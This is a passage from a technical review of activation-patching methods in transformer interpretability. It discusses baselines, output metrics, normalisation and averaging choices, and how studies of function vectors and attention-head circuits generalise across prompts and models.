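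Patching a head's recorded output involves no training, so the penalty cannot be applied there. Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that a smaller divergence may still activate a hidden pathway, and that they have no general way to tell which divergences are harmful.

Researchers can check how unusual a patched state is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for interventions on Gemma 3. The patched states had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 to the clean ones, but the normal range was 0.997 to 1.000, so a similarity above 0.99 can still be abnormal. The paper's comparison between two neighbouring token positions is more convincing. The interventions disturbed the activity about equally at both positions but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

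Automatic checks for abnormal patched activations can flag ordinary ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the normal average exceeds 2. This distance accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction, but it grows with the number of dimensions. For a normal distribution in 64 dimensions, the size of a head's value vector in GPT-2 small, a typical distance is about 8, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every ordinary activation. The library then labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the outputs, but patching a head that really matters would also have an effect that large.

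Better checks require cases where the correct verdict is known. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates such cases by giving a pretrained model extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. An intervention that activates one of these pathways is harmful by construction, so researchers can score the detection methods.

### Is any baseline neutral?

These results suggest a general objection, that a causal score depends as much on the baseline as on the head. Zero is an arbitrary value, a mean depends on the reference prompts, the effect of noise depends on its strength, and a matched prompt depends on which word the researcher changes. If no baseline is neutral, there may be no fact about how important a head is.

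Miller and colleagues accept the premise but reply that the baseline is part of the question. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input of a given length. The connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with identical information. Three automated methods had seemed to fail on this model because the researchers had searched with resampling but scored the results against the zero-ablation circuit. When resampling was used for both, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

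Both circuits are correct. One includes everything needed to compute the proportion from scratch, and the other includes what makes the answer differ between inputs. Miller and colleagues similarly suggest using zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name in the IOI task, and mean ablation to find the mechanism that determines which name it outputs.

This reply doesn't explain every disagreement. Zhang and Nanda used noise and a token swap to remove information about the same word, yet head 0.10 went from helpful under the swap to harmful under noise. A researcher who wants to know what the head does on ordinary sentences has good reason to prefer the swap. The baseline has to match the question and also keep the model in states where it works normally.

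Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation has a special status among baselines because it gives a unique answer to how well the model could perform without a component. That answer still depends on the prompts. A head that produces the same output on every IOI sentence would get a score of zero, because a constant can reproduce its output exactly. If that output signals that a name has occurred twice, the optimal constant preserves the signal, as would an average over ordinary IOI sentences. Removing the signal requires fitting the constant to sentences without a repeated name, which Wang and colleagues used to compute their average.

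## How the metric shapes the result

A patched run of GPT-2 produces a logit for each of about 50,000 tokens, and the researcher has to reduce these to a single number, the metric, before comparing heads. A head can look important on one metric and irrelevant on another, even in the same patched run.

### Six metrics

Let z(t) be the logit of token t and P(t) its probability. Let r be the right answer and w a chosen wrong answer.

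| Metric | Definition | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | P(r) | Which other tokens gain or lose, and most changes when P(r) is near 0 or 1 |
| Log probability | log P(r) | Which other tokens gain or lose, and further gains when P(r) is near 1 |
| Logit difference | z(r) − z(w) | All other tokens, and any change that r and w share |
| Probability ratio | P(r) / P(w) | The same as the logit difference |
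| KL divergence from the clean run | Σ P_clean(t) log [P_clean(t) / P(t)] | Whether a change favours the right answer |
| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which r is the top token | Any change that leaves the top token in place |

The difference between two log probabilities equals the logit difference, because both subtract the log of the same softmax denominator, which cancels. The probability ratio, which Vig and colleagues used with "he" and "she", is therefore the exponential of the logit difference.

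Suppose a model can give only two answers, and a patch always adds 1 to the logit difference:

| P(r) before | P(r) after | Change in probability | Change in log probability | Change in ratio | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | +0.08 | +0.92 | +0.09 | Still wrong |
| 0.40 | 0.64 | +0.24 | +0.48 | +1.15 | Wrong to right |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | +0.23 | +0.38 | +1.72 | Tie to right |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +32.6 | Still right |

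The patch does the same thing in every row, but only the logit difference changes by the same amount each time. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that this makes the logit difference the natural unit for a transformer. Each head adds a vector to the residual stream, and apart from the effect of the final layer norm, a given vector changes the logit difference by a fixed amount. A head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name adds 1 to the IOI logit difference, whatever the other heads do. The argument is weaker for heads that respond to how strongly the model already favours an answer, as many of the compensating heads do.

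Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 medium one layer after another on a prompt about the city of the Eiffel Tower. The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15 and barely changed at other layers. Its probability jumped around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly, and its log probability stopped rising soon afterwards. The layer a researcher identifies as decisive could therefore depend on which metric they use.

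This problem is most severe with accuracy. If ten heads each supply a tenth of what the model needs to get the answer right, patching any one of them may leave accuracy unchanged, or the one that pushes the model over the threshold may appear to be solely responsible. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous metrics for finding heads. Accuracy is more useful for testing whether a finished circuit gets the answer right.

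### Why probability can hide opposing heads

In Zhang and Nanda's token-swap experiment, measuring the logit difference revealed both negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, which reduce the model's preference for the correct name. Measuring probability instead did not reveal 11.10.

In the corrupted run, the right name from the original prompt had an average probability of only 0.03. A probability can't fall below zero, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Across all heads, the mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015. A harmful head had to score below −0.027, two standard deviations below the mean, to count as detected, and this threshold was close to the lowest possible score. On a prompt with exactly these average values, reaching it would mean cutting the odds of the right name about tenfold. Head 10.7 passed the threshold, but head 11.10, which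 scored −0.022, did not.

With Gaussian noise, the correct name had a probability of 0.13, which was high enough for both heads to pass the threshold. Replacing all the names with three unrelated ones lowered the original name's probability to 0.0005. Neither head was then detectable by probability, but both were still detectable by logit difference.

Noising has the same problem at the top of the probability scale. If the clean run gives the right answer a probability of 0.98, removing a head that lowers that probability can add at most 0.02. This matters less on the IOI task, where GPT-2 small gives the right name a mean probability of 0.49.

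With the token swap, KL divergence also detected both heads. It can register a strong negative effect because it includes the log probability of the correct name, which has no lower limit.

### Where factual recall appears to happen

The metric can also move an effect to a different part of the prompt. Zhang and Nanda tested this on MLP layers rather than attention heads, using GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts. They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at each token of the prompt. Earlier work had located factual recall at the last token of the subject, such as the end of a landmark's name. To test this, they added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

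| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token-swap corruption and probability as the metric, the last subject token looks like the place where the model recalls the fact. With logit difference as the metric, its effect is only slightly larger than that of the middle tokens, and it is smaller than theirs when noise replaces the token swap. Zhang and Nanda found the same pattern with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

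Part of the reason may be that probability exaggerates the gap between large and small effects when the right answer starts out unlikely. If the right answer has a probability of 0.02 and only one rival, a patch that adds 1 to the logit difference raises that probability by 0.03, while a patch that adds 4 raises it by 0.51, about sixteen times as much.

### What the logit difference cancels, and what it costs

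Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference because it cancels the effect of a head that raises the logits of all names equally. Patching such a head can still change the probability of "Mary" a good deal, because it changes the logit of "Mary" relative to those of words such as "the". The raw logit of "Mary" would also give this head a high score, and its zero point is arbitrary, since adding 1 to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

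But a patch can improve the logit difference merely by damaging the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that in a corrupted run the model usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so such a patch may lower the wrong answer's logit more than the right one's. Suppose a patch is applied to the invented corrupted run from the first section, which had logits of 12 for "Mary" and 15 for "John", and a clean logit difference of 3. If the patch lowers the logits to 11 and 11.5, the logit difference rises from −3 to −0.5 and the normalised score is 0.42. Yet the patch has made "Mary" less likely relative to any word whose logit didn't change. Reporting the two logits separately shows that both fell.

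The result also depends on the wrong answer that the researcher picks. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10 and two rivals, A and B, have logits of 9 and 7, and a patch lowers A to 6:

| Right answer compared with | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean of A and B | 2 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| Highest rival | 1 | 3 | +2 |

On the IOI task, the rival answer is easy to choose because the sentence contains only one other name. Other tasks have no obvious rival. For letter counting, Datta and colleagues used the mean logit of the two most probable wrong answers, which in practice were the other two counts among 1, 2 and 3. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the right answer's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four multiple-choice options, so that the metric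 can also capture components that work by lowering the wrong options' logits.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) compares the score of the right answer with that of the highest-scoring other token. This measures how close the model is to giving the right answer, but the other token can differ between the clean, corrupted and patched runs. In the table above, it changes from A to B, so the metric understates how far the patch lowered A's score.

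### KL divergence and the whole output

KL divergence compares the probabilities of all tokens with those in the clean run, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a competing token. It can detect a head that changes the probability of "the" or "her" without affecting either name. This is useful for studying the model's general behaviour, but on a narrow task it also captures many changes that may not matter to the researcher.

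When a researcher noises a clean run, KL divergence also doesn't show the direction of an effect. Removing a helpful head and removing a harmful head both move the output away from the clean run, so both raise the divergence. This loses information about single heads, but it can help when judging circuits. Suppose helpful heads add 8 to the logit difference and opposing heads subtract 4. A circuit with half of the helpful contribution and none of the opposing heads has a logit difference of 4, the same as the full model, so it appears complete. Heimersheim and Nanda mention KL divergence as a proposed remedy because it penalises deviations in either direction, though they regard the problem as unsolved. KL divergence would reveal the missing heads only if the circuit's output differed from the model's on some prompts.

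The same property makes KL divergence unusable for gradient estimates that start from the clean run, as Syed and colleagues point out. Its derivative with respect to the logit of token t is

P(t) − P_clean(t)

When the metric is KL divergence from the clean output, a gradient-based estimate that starts from the clean run assigns every head an effect of zero. Before any patch, the clean and patched probabilities are equal for every token, so the divergence is at its minimum and every derivative is zero. Larger changes do affect the metric. With two equally likely answers, changing the logit difference by 1 produces a divergence of 0.12, and changing it by 2 produces 0.43. Actual patching still works because it measures the divergence after the full change. Estimates that start from the corrupted run also avoid the problem, because the output there already differs from the clean one.

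Dura and colleagues combined Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, with the right answer's margin over its highest-scoring rival. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B mathematical word problems in two versions, one with a worked example that reasons step by step and one with an example that gives only the answer. They then copied head outputs from the reasoning run into the other run at the point where the model gives its answer. The divergence measured whether the patched output came to resemble that of the reasoning run, and the margin measured whether the right answer gained on its rival. The margin is necessary because a patch could reduce the divergence by changing the format or phrasing of the output without making the right number more likely. No single head produced a meaningful shift towards the reasoning run, so they went on to patch sets of heads together.

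### Answers longer than one token

All of these metrics are computed from the prediction of a single token. Many answers are several tokens long, and the right and wrong answers may start with the same one. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, 125 and 127 share the first token 1, so the logit difference at that token would be zero however accurate the model is.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read values from bar charts, scores whole answers. It uses teacher forcing, which means supplying the earlier tokens of a given answer before measuring the probability of the next one. An answer's score is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

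S(125) = log P(1) + log P(2 after 1) + log P(5 after 12)

The metric is the right answer's score minus the score of the answer to the altered chart. For 125 and 127 the first two terms are the same in both sums, which leaves

S(125) − S(127) = log P(5 after 12) − log P(7 after 12)

Here the metric is an ordinary logit difference at the one position where the answers differ. When answers differ earlier, it also includes how likely the model is to complete each answer given its beginning. The study patches image tokens and whole layers, but the same metric would work for heads.

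Teacher forcing can't show how an early mistake affects the rest of an answer. Suppose a patch makes the model begin with 9 instead of 1. The metric includes the lower probability of 1, but it still scores the next digit as though it followed a 1. Sun distinguishes two versions of the metric on this basis. Next-token patching measures the effect at each position, assuming the model has produced the right tokens so far. Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of whole sequences. Sun used KL divergence for both.

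The divergence between two distributions over sequences is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the continuations that the clean model might produce. Next-token patching considers only the expected answer instead of averaging over continuations. This takes less compute and is easier to interpret, and for short answers that the model nearly always gets right, the two methods should give similar results. A paragraph of reasoning has too many possible continuations to enumerate, so a researcher would have to sample them.

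### Dividing by the gap

Researchers usually divide a head's effect by the gap in the metric between the clean and corrupted runs. For one pair of prompts, this leaves the ranking of heads unchanged, since every head's effect is divided by the same number. Across many pairs, it can change the ranking because pairs with smaller gaps count for more.

A head's average normalised score depends on whether the division comes before or after the averaging. Suppose a head moves the logit difference by 1.2 on a pair with a gap of 6 and by 0.4 on a pair with a gap of 0.5. Dividing for each pair gives scores of 0.2 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.5, while dividing the total effect by the total gap gives 1.6 / 6.5, or about 0.25. The 26-head IOI circuit's original score of 87% came from averaging the logit differences before dividing. Miller and colleagues found that dividing for each prompt and then averaging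 gave substantially higher percentages. They also found consistently higher scores for "When John and Mary", where the subject's name comes first, than for "When Mary and John".

Small gaps also make scores unstable. Datta and colleagues kept a pair only if its gap exceeded 0.5. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* reports that none of its gaps was below 0.000001. This rules out division by zero, but a gap of 0.01 would pass the check and still multiply any fluctuation by 100.

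A strict cutoff changes which prompts the result describes. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who led the IOI study) also required a gap above 0.5, which left 96 to 121 of 200 pairs in each experiment. Its scores describe heads on prompts where the model responds clearly to the change, not on the other 40–50%.

A very large gap between the original and counterfactual losses can also mislead. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that when a model is confidently right, its loss becomes enormous if it processes the counterfactual input but is still scored against the original answer. Suppose the loss rises from 0.1 to 10, and a hypothesis about which routes matter misses the original loss by 1. The proportion explained is 1 − 1/9.9, or 90%. If the baseline is instead guessing evenly among ten answers, which has a loss of 2.3, the proportion is only 1 − 1/2.2,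 or 55%. They suggest this kind of denominator for such cases.

### Averaging over prompts

A head that adds 1 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero. Whether averaging is appropriate depends on the question. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of asking a model which of two animals is bigger. Some components may favour the more common word. If the prompts include equally many questions about which animal is smaller, the effects of those components on the right answer cancel, leaving only the components that deal with size. Averaging removes an irrelevant effect in this case, but it can also hide the errors of a hypothesis that predicts too high a loss on some inputs and too low a loss on others.

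Taking absolute values before averaging prevents cancellation, so the head above scores 1 instead of 0. But noise no longer cancels either, so a head whose effect varies randomly between −0.1 and +0.1 will score above zero however many prompts are averaged. Absolute values also remove the sign, so the score no longer distinguishes heads that help the answer from heads that oppose it.

Kramár and colleagues define a head's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but in their gradient estimates they take the absolute value for each pair before averaging, to reduce the risk that errors of opposite sign will cancel and hide an important head. The two quantities can therefore differ even if every estimate is perfect. A head with effects of +1 and −1 would have an estimate of 1 and a true contribution of 0. Taking absolute values first is a reasonable way to select heads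 for actual patching, because a false alarm adds only a few extra runs.

Effects can also cancel across heads. Wang gave three Pythia models four worked examples of a hidden rule, such as answering A if two numbers add up to more than 7, and asked for the label of a new pair. The metric was the right label's log probability minus the wrong label's. Wang divided the relevant heads into writers, which support the right label, and cancellers, which oppose it. In one experiment with Pythia-410M, zeroing eight writers lowered the metric by 0.25 and zeroing six cancellers raised it by 0.29. Zeroing all fourteen left it almost unchanged.

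Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect would not have revealed this structure. Wang checked the 20 highest-ranked heads in each of the three models. For one family of rules, they included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers across all three models. For the other family, they included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers.

Another of Wang's experiments used rules about whether the sum of the two numbers is divisible by a hidden number. Zeroing both groups in Pythia-410M lowered the average log-probability difference by 0.14 but raised accuracy from 55.6% to 64.0%. The two metrics can move in opposite directions because the average depends on the size of each change, while accuracy changes only when a difference crosses zero. For example, if an intervention changes the differences on three prompts from −0.1, −0.1 and 3 to 0.1, 0.1 and 2, the average falls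 from 0.93 to 0.73 while the number of correct answers rises from one to three.

Zeroing the heads may have raised accuracy by pushing the model towards the more common label rather than by improving its use of the examples. Most sums aren't divisible by the hidden number, which is 2, 3, 5 or 7. If Wang drew the numbers and rules evenly, a model that always gave the more common label would be right about 71% of the time. Overall accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, but reporting accuracy separately for each label would.

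### Comparing several metrics

Computing another metric takes almost no extra work once the patched run exists, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend recording several for every patch. Disagreements between metrics are often informative. If the logit difference rises while the right answer's log probability falls, the patch has probably weakened the wrong answer rather than restored the right one. A large KL divergence with an unchanged logit difference means the patch mainly affected other tokens. If the logit difference moves but accuracy doesn't, the head may be one of several contributors, none decisive alone. When metrics conflict, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, which makes sense for studying how the model chooses between two particular answers.

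A result is more credible when several metrics agree on it, especially if they measure different things. *Weight Patching* (2026), a study of how models follow instructions, compares KL divergence at the output with the similarity between a vector inside the model and a reference vector. The same heads stand out under both metrics, so the result is probably not just due to how one metric treats probabilities near 0 or 1.

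All the metrics are computed from the same patched run, so a fault in the patch can affect all of them, and their agreement can mislead. For example, under Gaussian noise, all three of Zhang and Nanda's metrics gave head 0.10 a negative score even though the head is helpful, though the logit difference was less negative. Changing the corruption removed the anomaly. Similarly, if other heads compensate for a missing one, every output metric will understate its importance.

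## From a causal score to a claim about what a head does

A patching score describes one intervention on one set of prompts. Researchers usually want to claim more than that, for example that a head copies names or identifies the task. The argument runs:

1. Patching this head changes this metric on these prompts.
2. Therefore the head carries this information.
3. Therefore the head performs this function in general.

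Neither inference is valid without further evidence, and the premise also needs checking. A researcher who scores every head and reports the highest has partly selected for chance error. If none of a model's 1,152 heads had any effect, and the errors in their scores were independent and normally distributed, the top head would still score about three standard errors above zero on average. So the effect has to reappear on new prompts. It should also exceed the effect of patching the same number of random heads, since any patch disturbs the model a little. Even then, the score depends on the baseline, and a low score may mean only that other heads compensated.

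It is harder to infer from an effect what information a head carries, because the head's output differs between two runs in several ways at once. In the IOI task, a patch could transfer a name, a position or the fact that a name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues separated the name from the position by patching from sentences in which only one of them had changed. Without such a comparison, the score is consistent with any of these possibilities.

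A claim that a head has a general function needs testing on prompts unlike those that led the researcher to the head, and ideally evidence of another kind. For the name mover heads, some of that evidence comes from their weights, which copy over 95% of the names tested. Many other heads have been given labels based on less evidence.

### Function vectors

Heads selected for in-context learning are a good test of whether claims about what a head does generalize, because researchers have studied them across many tasks, prompt formats and models. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without further training. For example, given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", the model should answer "dirty". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry information about the task from the examples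 to the point where the model answers.

They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. Next they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed any consistent task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The head's causal indirect effect on that prompt is

P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head patched) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

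The average indirect effect is the mean of this quantity over prompts and then over tasks. It tends to be higher for heads that help with many tasks, but a head can also score high by helping a lot with one. With six tasks, a head that adds 0.30 on one task and nothing on the others gets the same score as a head that adds 0.05 on all six.

In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 448 heads, Todd and colleagues kept the ten heads with the highest scores. The sum of these heads' average outputs on a task is the task's function vector. Adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model had these effects on accuracy, averaged over six tasks:

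| Model | No examples | With the vector | Shuffled examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly from ten intact examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. They are good evidence that the vector carries information about the task, because it is an average over prompts with different words and so can't simply contain the answer to the current question. The choice of heads also matters, because adding the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream raised accuracy without examples to only 9.5%.

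Todd and colleagues also tested whether function vectors work in other contexts. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', the antonym vector raised the share of antonyms from 0.3% to 67.7%. They concluded that function vectors are robust to changes in context. The heads also seem to matter in normal use. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablated heads in 12 models and found that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads rather than induction heads, especially in larger models.

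### One concept in three formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) asked whether these heads represent a concept the same way when the format changes. They presented each of seven relations, such as antonyms and causes, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. In two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models, they selected heads by average indirect effect over all three formats. They then compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

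The vectors grouped by prompt format. In Llama 3.1-70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were almost at right angles. They stayed separate even when the multiple-choice prompts asked for a word instead of a letter.

Opiełka and colleagues then chose heads in a different way. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, and correlated this similarity with whether the two prompts shared a concept. They call the sum of the highest-ranked heads' outputs a concept vector. No head was in the top five by both methods in any of the four models. The rankings overlap more further down. In Llama 3.1-8B, the two top-100 lists share 28 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

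They compared the vectors on prompts that mix two tasks, with antonym examples followed by English–French translations. One prompt ends with the word "salty". The antonym vectors had these effects on the next token, in percentage points of probability:

| Source of the vector | Function vector mainly promotes | Concept vector mainly promotes |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
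| French questions | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), as in "sucré" and "doux" | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

This is a single prompt, but the broader results follow the same pattern. Function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had more consistent effects when the formats differed. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple choice" instead of "antonym".

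The low similarity doesn't fully establish this. Suppose two vectors share a concept component of length 1, and each also has its own format component of length 5, with all three components at right angles. Their cosine similarity is only 1/26, or about 0.04. Opiełka and colleagues' patching across formats suggests that something useful transfers. Inserting a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into shuffled English questions raised the right answer's probability by up to 0.23. In the other direction, the largest effect was 0.02. Patching in the average from a different concept would show whether the 0.23 comes from the concept or from a general push towards sensible answers.

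The concept heads' outputs, by contrast, track the concept across formats, but patching these heads had no notable effect, and their vectors didn't make the model do a task that was absent from the prompt. The heads may detect a concept without carrying out the task, or they may be backups for other heads. Either way, a high causal score is poor evidence that a head's representation is abstract.

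Even for the same concept, which heads matter depends on how the prompt presents the task. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from written instructions instead of examples. These vectors also improved accuracy on prompts without examples, but they came mostly from different heads than the example-based vectors.

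### Other model families

Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Llama 2. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried function vectors and a related method, task vectors, on a much wider range of models. (A task vector copies the whole residual stream at one layer, so it involves no choice of heads.) The full study covers up to 36 models from 14 families, with 11 tasks for these two methods. The table gives the share of model–task combinations in which a vector, used without examples, recovered at least half or at least 90% of the model's accuracy with five examples:

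| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

The accuracies in the "best settings" row are optimistic because, for each combination, the row reports the highest accuracy across eight numbers of heads, eight vector strengths and every layer. That is up to 2,048 settings for a 32-layer model, with only 50 test words.

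In some models, the task depends on more than a few heads. In Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector for naming a country's capital had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Translation from English generally needed more heads than translation into English. Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural difference that explained the variation among models.

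When a vector fails to steer a model, the heads it was built from may still matter, because the researcher may have added the vector at the wrong layer or strength. But the failures do show that we can't assume results from GPT-J hold in other models. Ten heads may be enough to transfer a task in one model, while another may use hundreds for the same task.

### When the patch removes the problem

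A patch can have a large, real effect for a reason that has little to do with the function under study. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied how models handle contradictory examples. In one task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to infer which from examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14". One example follows a different operation from the rest. Across both tasks and all four models, a single conflicting example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average. When it changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong on the arithmetic task, the wrong answer followed the conflicting example's operation 81% of the time.

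Jiao and colleagues wanted to locate the heads that resolve conflicts between the examples in a prompt, and they argue that patching is the wrong tool for this. The clean activity comes from a prompt in which all the examples agree. Patching it into an early head that detects the odd example removes the conflict before any later head has to resolve it. The answer improves, so the early head appears to resolve conflicts when it only detects the odd example. They call these results systematic false positives.

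They are false positives only for the claim about function, because the early head does affect the answer. The argument also applies mainly to patching that lets later heads respond. Path patching to the output, with all later heads frozen, would not count the early head's effect of reducing what later heads have to compute.

Jiao and colleagues instead use logit attribution, which multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix to find its direct contribution to each answer. They take the head's contribution to the right operation's answer minus its contribution to the odd operation's answer, and score the head by how much this difference falls when the odd example appears. Because nothing is patched, each head processes the real conflict.

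But the head that writes the answer to the output may not be the one that determines it. A circuit might contain a detector that identifies the odd example, a resolver that combines the evidence into an answer, and a messenger that copies that answer to the output. Patching clean activity into any one of the three restores the right answer, so all three get full scores. Logit attribution assigns the whole effect to the messenger, so it avoids mistaking the detector for the head that determines the answer, but it also misses the resolver.

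Jiao and colleagues recognise that logit attribution doesn't establish causal influence, so they also masked the late heads it selects and a group of earlier heads that attend strongly to particular examples and change a lot when those examples change. The best relative improvements in performance were 10.3% for the late heads and 11.1% for the earlier ones, but 18 of the 24 combinations of model, head type and number of heads gave less than 5%, and the median was about 2%. Masking random heads made performance worse by 0.4–4.9%, so the selected heads differ from arbitrary ones. However, masking a head could also improve performance if the head only passes on a wrong answer computed elsewhere.

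Modest evidence suggests that the late heads matter for more than one task. In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the top 20 also ranked in the top 20 for a second task, about the meanings of invented words. Masking the ten heads selected on that task improved performance on the arithmetic task by an average of 3.8% across the models.

A better patching experiment would keep the conflict in both runs. The position of the odd example affects how often the models fail, so a researcher could pair two prompts with the same odd example in different places, one that the model answers correctly and one that it doesn't. The clean activity would then come from a run in which the model answered correctly despite the conflict. An early head that barely responded to the odd example in the clean run could still score highly, but the design would no longer guarantee that the patch removes the conflict.

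### The same rule with different words

Wessel shows how to test whether a patch carries a rule or just the words that came with it. The prompts contain three-word patterns, either ABA, in which the last word repeats the first, or ABB, in which it repeats the second. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had traced the ability to complete these patterns to three groups of heads. Abstraction heads turn words into variables, symbolic induction heads predict the next variable, and retrieval heads turn that variable back into a word. To separate the effect of the rule from that of the word, Yang and colleagues used two kinds of prompt pairs. One kind changes the rule but keeps the answer word, and the other keeps the rule but changes the answer word.

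Wessel patched activity from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. The two prompts normally shared words, so copied words could explain some of any gain. A "shuffled-token" donor removes this possibility by following the same rule with entirely different words. For the ABA rule, accuracy was:

| Condition | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 16.5% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
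| Induction heads, shared words | 70.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Induction heads, different words | 54.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% |
| All three groups | 87.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Same number of random heads | 9.0% | 66.5% | 30.0% |

Llama's induction heads transferred the rule just as well with different words. In Gemma and Qwen, only 69% and 52% of the gain remained, so part of what their heads transfer depends on the particular words. Testing with only the ordinary donor would have made the heads in all three models look equally abstract.

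With 208 heads in Gemma, a 5% significance threshold would admit about ten by chance. Wessel's test guards against this by randomly flipping the signs of the scores 5,000 times, recording the highest average score of any head each time, and accepting only heads whose average score exceeds 95% of these maxima.

The same study connects the circuit to function vectors. A vector built from 29 of Gemma's heads raised ABA accuracy without examples from 1% to 86%. Disabling the retrieval heads cut this to 13%, while disabling the induction heads cut it only to 65%. Wessel infers that the vector largely replaces the induction heads' output as input to the retrieval heads. This is plausible, but the vector was 25 times its natural size, and at its natural size accuracy was only 2%. The experiment therefore shows how the later heads can respond to a very strong signal, and they may respond differently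 to an ordinary one.

In Gemma, the same induction head and retrieval head had the largest effects on a second task, continuing letter sequences. The leading abstraction heads were different, so a head's label from one task may not fit it on another, even within a single circuit.

### Held-out pairs

Gandikota and colleagues tested what information a patch transfers, and they used separate data to find heads and to test them. Their task is to read the letter from the panel with a named shape. Each kind of information that a patch might transfer leads to a different letter, so the answer indicates which kind was transferred.

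They patched all 1,152 heads one at a time on 200 discovery pairs and ranked them. They used another 100 validation pairs to choose how many of the top heads to keep, and reported results on 500 other pairs. They drew the random comparison heads from the same layers as the selected heads. This is stricter than Wessel's control, since a head in another layer may have no effect only because it acts too early or too late.

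| Heads | What the patch should change | Success with selected heads | With random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 binding heads | The panel that the model reads | 85.9% | At most 0.1% |
| 32 gaze heads (queries only) | The panel that the model reads | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| 16 language heads | The language of the answer | 95.3% | 0.0% |

Luck in selecting the heads can't explain gaps this large on new pairs. Gandikota and colleagues also tested the route between groups of heads. Another 16 "relay" heads carry the panel's location from the word for the shape to the end of the prompt. When only these heads could read the result of the binding-head patch, the model still switched panels in 89.0% of cases. When they read the original values instead, the original answer returned in 99.8% of cases.

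The evidence for generality is stronger for some groups of heads than for others. The binding heads had the same function when the question named a colour instead of a shape. But when the task was to name a shape or a drawn object, a new search found a partly different set of gaze heads. "Reads the panel" is therefore too broad a description of the original 32 gaze heads, because some of them may be specific to letters.

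### Heads that follow a hint

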